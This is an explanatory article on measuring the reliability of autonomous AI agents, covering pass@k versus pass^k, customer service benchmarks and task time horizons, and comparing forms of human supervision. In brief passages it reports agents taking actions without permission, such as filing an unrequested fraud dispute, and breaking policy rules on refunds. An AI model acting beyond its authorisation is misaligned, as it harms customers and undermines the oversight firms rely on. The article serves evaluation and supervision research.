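# Reliability, peak capability and human supervision of autonomous AI agents

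## Two kinds of agent and four ways to supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, searching files or editing records, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent processes receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, assigns a category and submits the expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

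A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Two runs of the same task can go differently because the language model inside the agent chooses its words partly by chance. The agent may open a different file first or phrase a question to a customer differently, and a small early difference can change the outcome. The outcome also depends on the software around the model, including its instructions and tools, so a success rate measures the whole configuration and not the model alone.

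Because an agent's results vary between runs, it can be good in two ways. A dependable agent reaches an adequate result almost every time, while a brilliant but erratic one often fails but sometimes reaches an excellent result. A company will probably want the dependable agent for filing expenses. A mathematician looking for a new proof may prefer the erratic one, since one success in a hundred runs would be enough. Which agent is safer and more useful depends a good deal on what people do while it works and after it finishes, so the agent and its supervision should be chosen together.

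### What the usual measurements capture

The two agents differ in the quality of their results as well as the probability of getting them. Benchmarks usually record only the probability. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, gives a run a score of 1 if the final database matches the correct one and the agent's replies contain the necessary information, and 0 otherwise. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and fails the whole run if any check fails.

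A decent reason to grade pass or fail is that graders agree with each other more often than they do on a scale from 1 to 5, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out. The paper also lists the absence of partial credit among the common causes of misleading agent scores, because it hides work that is mostly right. Pass/fail grading also hides differences among passing results, since one that barely meets the requirements counts as much as a superb one.

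Many benchmarks lose further information by reporting only single-run success rates under ideal conditions, a limitation that *ReliabilityBench* (2026) finds in several well-known ones. Repeated runs of the same task allow three different measures:

- pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds.
- pass^k is the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed.

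Pass@k comes from research on programs that write code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, adopted the idea from earlier work and introduced its standard estimator. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one try each and 70.2% with 100 tries each. The paper notes that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of the k attempts. Without the oracle, much of the gain disappears. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one try. With 100 tries, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose an attempt, but 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. So pass@k measures what an agent can achieve if someone or something can recognize a correct attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k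 for work such as customer service, where this helps little because the agent has to succeed repeatedly.

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its runs are independent, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. In *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, Schmid (2025) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights and succeeds 70% of the time. Its pass@3 is 97.3% and its pass^3 is 34.3%, so the same agent can look nearly perfect or unreliable depending on which number its developer publishes.

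That calculation assumes a 70% chance of success on every task. Suppose instead that an agent always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the other 30%. Its pass@1 is also 70%, but so are its pass@3 and pass^3, because repeating a run never changes the result. Researchers therefore have to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task separately and then average the results, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains. Putting the overall average into the formula generally gives a different number. In practice, a researcher runs a task n times, counts c successes, and calculates what share of all possible groups of k runs contains at least one success (for pass@k) or only successes (for pass^k).

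Pass^k reflects whether an agent's failures fall on the same tasks each time. It is not the chance of a run of successes across different tasks. Either of these 70% agents has a 34.3% chance of correctly answering three different customer requests drawn at random. If the failures fall on the same tasks, an operator can identify those tasks and send them to a person, but if they fall at random, the operator can't separate tasks this way because any run could fail.

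Real agents lie between the two extremes. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use in software products, Moonshot's Kimi-K3 had the highest average, 73.8% over three runs per task. If it were equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass@3 would be about 98% and its pass^3 about 40%. An all-or-nothing agent with the same average would score 73.8% on both. Kimi-K3's measured pass@3 was 87.6% and its pass^3 was 58.8%.

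Two agents with almost the same average can fall at quite different points in this range. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. Two of the models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, are well suited to this comparison.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| pass^20 | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
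| Tasks solved in some runs | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks solved in no run | 147 | 31 |

The gap in pass@1 is well within the margin of error, so the two agents would look equal on a leaderboard that showed only the average. On most tasks, GPT-6 Astra either succeeds consistently or fails consistently. If its chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, its pass^20 would have been around 0.002%. Kimi-K3 can do nearly every task some of the time. The pair only partly illustrates the contrast between a dependable agent and a brilliant one, because both models faced the same pass/fail checks and nothing in the data suggests that Kimi-K3's rarer successes were better work.

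Training can also shift one measure and leave another in place. Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on rewards from their benchmark, which raised its pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions, they found almost no difference in pass@20 and a more noticeable gain in pass^k. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks that it could already solve sometimes. (Success rates are themselves only one part of reliability, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.)

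### Four kinds of supervision

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a definition of human oversight as a deliberately assigned activity in which one or more people monitor what an AI system does and produces, and intervene when their judgment or the rules call for it. The phrase "human in the loop" covers several quite different arrangements, which vary in when the person looks, what they can see, and what they can still change.

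**Step approval** means that a person must agree to each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic lets users sort actions into those that Claude may always take, those that need approval and those that it may never take. A user might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends. Under step approval, nothing happens without consent, including irreversible actions, whose effects people cannot practically undo, but the person has to make a decision about every action. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* describes the person in this position as a gate, and warns that a gate which people pass routinely provides no oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each action as impossible once agents carry out long and complex chains of actions.

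In **checkpoint review**, a person inspects the work at chosen points, such as after the plan or after each stage. For example, in the Plan Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the agent presents its whole plan, and the user edits and approves it before the agent carries it out. This moves the person's attention from individual actions to the overall strategy. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. The user may approve a sensible plan to clear out old test records, and the agent may then name the wrong table.

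In **result review**, a person inspects only the finished work. This requires no human attention while the agent is running, and it works well where a bad result is easy to recognize. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that result review is not enough for agents in general, because AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that reviewing outputs does not detect. The person also sees the work too late to prevent anything the agent did along the way.

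**Watching with the power to interrupt** means that a person follows the run as it happens and stops it if something looks wrong. This is faster than step approval because the agent does not wait for permission, but the person has to notice the problem in time. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, real power to interrupt requires that the person can inspect evidence, change the plan, pause the run, revoke the agent's access and restore a safe state. If the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person can no longer prevent it.

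*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives some evidence on which of these methods people use. It draws on interviews with 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025. The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. Many also put effort into planning with the agent and cutting large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched runs in real time, and those who did mostly skimmed or relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. One developer found that redirecting an agent halfway did not work, and would instead stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, so an interruption can mean redoing a whole run.

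The developers reviewed an agent's work more strictly when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent work unchecked on a prototype. Some also limited the agent in advance, for example with a list of things it may never delete, which leaves fewer mistakes for later supervision to catch.

The sample is small, 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and agents in mid-2025 handled shorter tasks than today's. Habits may also change with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which covers Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, reports that experienced users approve fewer individual actions than newcomers but interrupt more often.

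### A worked example

An invented example shows how the type of agent and the type of supervision interact. Suppose a firm can give a task to either of two agents. Agent A succeeds in 95% of its runs, and each success is worth 60. Agent B succeeds in 30% of its runs, but each success is worth 100. A failure that nobody notices costs 50, perhaps because the firm acts on a wrong figure. Running either agent costs nothing.

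Without any check, A is worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 50 = 54.5 per task. B is worth 0.30 × 100 − 0.70 × 50 = −5, so the firm would do better to leave the task undone than to give it to B unsupervised.

The firm now adds a result review that is never wrong and costs 5 per try. It throws away every failure and lets B try again, up to five tries in total. B's pass@5, the chance that at least one try succeeds, is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83.2%. Since the firm stops at the first success, it pays for 2.77 reviews on average, which cost about 13.9. B is then worth 83.2 − 13.9, or about 69, clearly more than A.

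Part of this improvement comes from the check and part from the retries. With a check but only one try, B is worth 25, because the firm no longer acts on bad results. A second try raises that to 42.5, a third to about 55, and a fourth to about 63. B therefore needs three tries to match an unchecked A. The same check barely raises A's value, from 54.5 to 54.7, because A produces so few failures to catch.

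B's advantage depends on the cost of checking. At 10.3 per check, B delivers 54.5, the same as A without supervision. If one unit is a dollar and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, B is the better choice only if the reviewer can tell a good result from a bad one within about ten minutes. That is plenty of time to check a program with a thorough set of tests, but very little for a legal opinion or a research paper.

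The example's result depends heavily on three assumptions. One is that B's tries are independent. If B instead always succeeded on 30% of tasks and never on the others, its average would be the same, but five checked tries would be worth only 11, because the firm would keep paying to check attempts that could not have succeeded.

It also assumes that the check is perfect. A checker that lets some wrong results through brings back part of the cost of 50, and more tries give wrong results more chances to get through.

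Finally, it assumes that failed tries are harmless, so the firm can discard them with no other effects. On average, B fails 1.94 times per task under this scheme. If each failed try did as little as 8 units of damage before anyone reviewed it, A would again be the better agent. If each did 50, B would be worth about −28, even with a flawless review of every result. This damage happens during the run, so a firm that still wanted to use B would need someone or something to stop harmful actions before B took them.

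## Customer service agents: one try per customer

In the worked example, the erratic agent B came out ahead only because the firm could run it up to five times and throw away the failures. A customer service agent normally gets one conversation with each customer. It may issue a refund or cancel a flight during that conversation, and few customers would sit through four more attempts so that the firm could keep the best one. Customer service therefore fairly clearly needs a dependable agent, which makes it a good setting for examining how dependable agents are.

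### How τ-bench works

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024, simulates this work in an online shop and an airline. The shop has 115 tasks and a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline has 50 tasks, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent reads and changes the database through tools, and it has a written policy that sets out what it may do. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see.

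In one shop task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The agent passes if the return is the only change it makes to the database and its replies include both amounts.

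The researchers wrote each instruction so that the policy allows only one correct final database. A program can then grade the run without judging how the conversation went. This method lets some bad runs pass. An agent that returns the bottle without first asking Davis to confirm has broken the policy, but the final database is the same as if it had asked.

In 2024 the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which succeeded in 61.2% of single runs in the shop and 35.2% in the airline. In the shop, its chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task (pass^8) was only about 25%. The customer's request and the database stayed the same across the eight runs, so only the wording of the conversation could vary. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

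Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failed runs by hand. In 55% of them the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong information, in 25% it misapplied the policy, and in most of the rest it dealt with only part of the request. A second try would often be useless, as one failure shows. The shop allows one exchange per order, so the agent has to collect every item before it acts. A customer wanted to exchange two items, but the agent exchanged the first straight away, which made the second exchange impossible.

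### Current scores

Agents have since nearly solved some versions of the test. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard for technical support tasks in which the customer must also carry out some steps, lists two models at 99.1%. Scores on the airline tasks are lower. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers' models, listed a best score of 80.0% on November 20, 2026, for GPT-5.1. However, it runs the test to compare providers rather than to find the most capable model.

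Agents score much lower on harder versions of the test. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built the original, adds a bank with 698 internal documents. A typical task draws on about 19 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on one run and 9.3% on all four. Even when the researchers gave the agent the right documents, the best result was around 40%, so searching was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% on one run and 20.6% on all four. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, whose set-up may differ from Sierra's, three newer models score just above 50%, led by Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%.

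More eager agents do worse in this setting. Sierra found that many models did everything the customer needed and then took an extra action without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card.

Telephone work is even harder. In *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio. Difficult customers may be another weak point. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) simulates emotional customers in ten kinds of business. The open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an average pass^3 of 32.2%, and the larger of two Qwen3 models scored 13.8% without extended reasoning. Neither is among the strongest models available, so these results mainly concern firms that want to run a cheap model.

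Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the banking pass^4 score more than doubled, while pass@1 rose by a bit less than half. This doesn't show that reliability is improving faster than accuracy, because pass^4 generally rises with accuracy. For an agent equally likely to succeed on every task, that increase in pass@1 alone would have more than quadrupled pass^4. Researchers need measures that separate reliability from accuracy to find out whether agents are becoming more dependable as well as more capable.

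### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Researchers at Princeton University attempted this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA is a set of 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, but the researchers used only 26 because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

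Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and used a language model to look for rule violations.

**Consistency** means that an agent behaves the same way each time it repeats a task. The main measure is outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The overall score is the average across tasks.

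The variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. The formula divides the variance by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)².

An agent that fails every time also scores 1, since p is then 0 and (−1)² is 1. This is deliberate, because the measure is meant to capture whether people can predict the outcome. If an agent always fails at a request, a firm can give that request to a human employee instead. In the results published on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

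However, the formula does not fully separate consistency from accuracy, because it gives very weak and very strong agents an advantage over middling ones. An agent that succeeds in 10% of runs overall scores at least 0.64, no matter how its successes are spread across tasks, while one that succeeds in half of its runs can score 0.

The researchers also measured whether agents take the same kinds of action in each run, in the same order and at a similar cost. Agents repeated the kinds of action more consistently than their order.

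**Robustness** is whether performance holds up when conditions change. The score is an agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most models' accuracy held up well when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instruction reduced accuracy more, by an amount that varied considerably between models. That is worrying for customer service, where people phrase the same request in different ways, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".

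**Predictability** is whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a successful run received a higher confidence rating than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help tell successes from failures.

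Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of only 0.54.

The study defines **safety** narrowly, combining how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violation is. On τ-bench, the rules covered unauthorized changes, wrong amounts of money, identity checks and customers who try to talk the agent out of following the policy. Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have a good average.

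### How far the findings go

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Results for single measures, such as discrimination on GAIA, are better evidence than the gap between the overall accuracy and reliability trends. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability has less room to rise because weak agents already score high on it. Failing consistently raises their score, and most agents do well on robustness.

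The study also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more. This is plausible, but some of the effect could come from the consistency formula, since a small model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on that task.

The Princeton study has several other limits. It has only 26 airline tasks, so each one is worth almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers used a single software set-up for each benchmark. Where possible, they also used the setting that makes a model's word choices least random, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use. In an earlier version of the study, some agents could find GAIA's answers in a nearby file or on websites that hosted copies, and a mistake in the consistency formula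 gave a score of 0 to every task whose five runs did not all agree. The published version corrects both problems.

The Princeton study describes weak reliability as an industry-wide plateau, with the leading companies close together. This may no longer hold for newer models, since GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent than Kimi-K3 on Li and colleagues' business tasks. However, the two studies used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable.

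The researchers answer two objections to their approach. One is that reliability will improve as accuracy improves, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They agree that this is true of a perfect model, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

The τ-bench scores partly support the objection. An average of 99.1%, as on the telecom tasks, guarantees a pass^8 of at least 93%, however the failures are spread. An average of 51.3%, as on the banking tasks, guarantees only about 0.5%, though the true figure is probably much higher because failures tend to cluster. Capability does bring consistency once a task is nearly solved, so the objection is right about simple support work but, for now, wrong about banking. High benchmark accuracy also does not show how an agent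 responds to unusual wording or how bad its remaining failures are.

The other objection is that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. The researchers reply that users can change the weights or leave out a measure that does not suit their purpose. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for one overall reliability score. An airline needs its agent to make the same decision for two passengers in the same situation. It may care much less about the order in which the agent looked up the booking and the baggage rules, unless someone has to audit the process later.

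### When tools fail

Real customer service software times out and returns errors. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models cope with such failures on 161 office tasks involving services such as email, calendars and help desks. It made each call to a service fail with a probability of 0%, 20%, 40% or 60%, either by returning an error or by taking a few seconds longer than usual.

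As the failure rate rose from 0% to 60%, pass@3 stayed nearly flat, while pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best: its pass^3 dropped from 70.8% to 56.5%, and its pass@3 dropped by about 4 points. Additional models lost an average of 3.1 points of pass@3 and 9.3 points of pass^3.

Some of this difference is arithmetic. Suppose faults lower an agent's chance of success on every task from 90% to 80%, so that it fails one customer in five instead of one in ten. Its pass@3 barely moves, from 99.9% to 99.2%, because only one of three tries has to succeed. Its pass^3, which requires all three to succeed, falls from 72.9% to 51.2%.

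The result seems to conflict with Princeton's finding that most models tolerate tool failures, but the two tests differ. Princeton's test stopped at a failure rate of 20% and compared average accuracy, which falls less than pass^3 when an agent becomes slightly less dependable. Claw-Eval also gives 20% of each run's score for recovering from errors, and a run with no errors gets those marks automatically. Part of the measured drop therefore reflects a stricter standard, because an agent that meets no faults can pass after completing about 69% of the work, while one that meets faults and recovers from none has to complete about 94%.

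A separate comparison in Claw-Eval, without injected faults, gives clearer support to the claim that peak capability is improving faster than reliability.

| Model | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 21.4 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 73.9% | 57.1% | 16.8 |
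| GLM 5.2 | 83.2% | 65.8% | 17.4 |

In all three pairs, the newer model scores higher on both measures, but pass@3 rose more than pass^3, even though pass^3 had more room to rise. Tasks that an agent always fails cannot explain this difference, because they add nothing to either score.

Agents can also fail consistently. In one task, the agent gets an email request to notify "Manager Zhang" about a meeting, and the contact list has three people with that surname. Nine of the 14 models in the main test scored zero in all three runs because they wrote to one of these people without asking which Zhang was meant. Princeton's formula would give all nine a perfect consistency score on this task. A rule requiring them to check ambiguous names would have helped, unlike running them again.

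Asking good questions matters in longer conversations too. Claw-Eval includes 38 consultations in which a simulated client reveals important facts only when asked. Across 13 models, the quality of an agent's questions had a correlation of 0.87 with its pass^3, while the number of rounds had almost no correlation with it.

Ye and colleagues also give a reason to doubt safety scores that rely on a language model as judge, as Princeton's do. They gave such a judge the full transcript and the grading code, and it missed 12 of 27 violations that a program found by matching the agent's actions against fixed rules. It missed the same 12 when they added the complete service logs. In a larger sample, it missed 37 of 96. A firm that checks its agent's conversations only with another model may overlook many violations.

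### Assisting a person or replacing one

How much reliability a firm needs depends on whether the agent assists an employee or replaces one. The Princeton study calls the first augmentation and the second automation. If an employee edits the agent's draft before sending it, a bad suggestion wastes a little time, but if the agent answers the customer itself, its mistakes take effect immediately. The researchers argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable on its own.

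The distinction explains how an imperfect agent can be worth having, but the 90% threshold is too simple as a general rule. A wrong answer about opening hours does far less harm than a wrong refund, and human employees also make mistakes. A firm would have to compare the agent's mistakes with those of its current staff, including how much each kind costs.

Many firms avoid the choice by letting an agent work alone for only a short time. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sierra's banking tasks take about ten tool calls on average, and some need as many as 33. A ten-step limit would therefore allow enough steps for a simple request but interrupt a complicated one, and agents' scores start to fall at roughly that point.

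Another response is to have a person take over the conversation. Meta has tested having human callers take over from its phone agent, and the agents in τ-bench have a tool for transferring a customer to a human. This can make the customer's one try succeed when the agent alone would have failed.

Transferring a conversation to human staff helps only if the agent would have failed it. Suppose an agent succeeds with 80% of customers, and the firm transfers the 20% of conversations in which the agent is least confident. If the agent's confidence perfectly separated success from failure, staff would receive every conversation it would have failed. If its confidence were no better than guessing, the agent would still fail 20% of the customers it kept, or 16% of all customers. At a discrimination score of 0.54, the firm would be much closer to the second case.

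Princeton researchers asked agents to rate their confidence after they had finished, when a customer service agent may already have changed a booking. A firm could use that rating to decide which customers to call back, but it would need an earlier warning to prevent a mistake.

Firms can prevent some mistakes without relying on the agent's judgment. In τ-bench, the software rejects any payment method that is not in the customer's profile. But the airline's baggage allowance appears only in the written policy, and the agent has to enter how many bags the passenger must pay for. A real airline could have its software calculate that number and require an employee's approval for refunds above a set amount. Most customers would still get an immediate answer, and employees would need to approve only the few actions that could cost the most.

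## Long tasks: how success falls with length and how often to check

Most customer service requests take an AI agent only a few actions. Rewriting a program in another programming language or training a small model can take a skilled person a day or more, and a firm that gives such work to an agent has to decide how long to let it run between checks. That depends on how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and on what people can still do about a failure when they find it.

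### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve to the results, in which the agent's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1/(1 + (t/H)^β). H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

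The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. When an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person. The horizon doesn't measure the volume of work either. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could split them up. A two-hour horizon is also based on the time taken by professionals who had never seen the project before. Someone who knew it well could be much faster.

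METR's estimates are also very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few were left to show where its limit lay. METR's 80% horizon for the same model is only about 70 minutes. A separate fit to METR's public data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) implies similar horizons of 11 hours at 50% and 68 minutes at 80%.

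For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the figures are about 17 hours and 3 hours, although Naam puts the second at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The 17-hour figure deserves little weight because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method. METR (2026) lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% after correcting a modeling mistake. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

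In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

### A constant chance of failing

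*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) offers a simple explanation for why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at two days' work. Suppose the agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, is constant. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

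With a hazard of h per hour, an agent's chance of completing t hours of work is e^(−ht), the formula for radioactive decay. The chance is 50% when t is 0.693/h, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The 80% horizon is 0.223/h, about a third of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about 0.010/h, about a seventieth of it. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

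Ord estimates from the model that agents will reach a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%, assuming horizons double every seven months, as METR originally found. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months, which would shorten the lag to about two years.

When Ord proposed the model, METR's best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is a quarter, close enough to the predicted third given the noise. Claude Opus 4.6 fits less well. Its 50% horizon of 12 hours predicts an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, more than three times METR's figure. If its true 50% horizon were 5 hours, the bottom of the interval, the predicted 80% horizon would be about 1.6 hours, so imprecise measurement could explain much of the gap.

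*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives similar numbers with a quite different account. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, as if the agent and the task were opponents in a chess match. The agent's chance of success on a task of length t is then H/(H + t), where H is its 50% horizon, so its 80% horizon is H/4 and its 99% horizon is H/99. In this account, long tasks may be harder from the start, so nothing has to accumulate during a run. The two accounts suggest different kinds of supervision. A person checking at intervals can catch failures that arrive at random during the work, but if the task is too hard for the agent, the checks will mostly reveal the same failure repeatedly.

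### Whether the hazard changes during a task

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard is constant by fitting the more flexible Weibull distribution to METR's data. The distribution gives the chance of success on a task of length t as e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for the people who did the same tasks. The human value would mean that people who get through the first part of a task rarely fail later.

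These fits changed Ord's mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded in February 2026 that agents probably do not have a half-life after all. A falling hazard means that agents do better on very long tasks than the constant hazard predicts, but worse on short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the three formulas give these horizons at higher success rates:

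| | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| Difficulty as a rating | 3 hours | 1.3 hours | 7 minutes |
| Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 37 seconds |

A firm that needs 99% reliability could therefore trust the same agent with ten minutes of work or with less than one minute, and the data cannot show which. When Hamilton compared the Weibull formula with METR's own curve, each fitted better for seven models. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart where failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR's current collection has 228. For similar reasons, METR does not publish 99% horizons, since a few broken tasks could change the result.

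A deeper problem is that these curves can show a falling hazard even when the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 10 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. Across all tasks, 28% of runs fail in the first hour, but only 7% of the remaining runs fail in the tenth, because almost all the runs that last that long are on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

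Zhao proves that any curve of the kind METR fits could come from tasks in which the hazard rises, so even a perfectly measured curve cannot show that the hazard falls. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs as in one run of a task with the same hazard that is twice as long. The task length at which it succeeds in both runs half of the time should then be half of its ordinary 50% horizon. That length should be less than half of the horizon if the hazard falls during a task and more than half if it rises.

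The test gives no sign of a falling hazard in METR's runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two-run horizon is about 69% of the ordinary one, with an interval from 53% to 82%, which suggests a rising hazard. The same is true of nine of the ten strongest models in METR's current data. But when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times METR had estimated rather than measured, none of the ten showed a clear rise.

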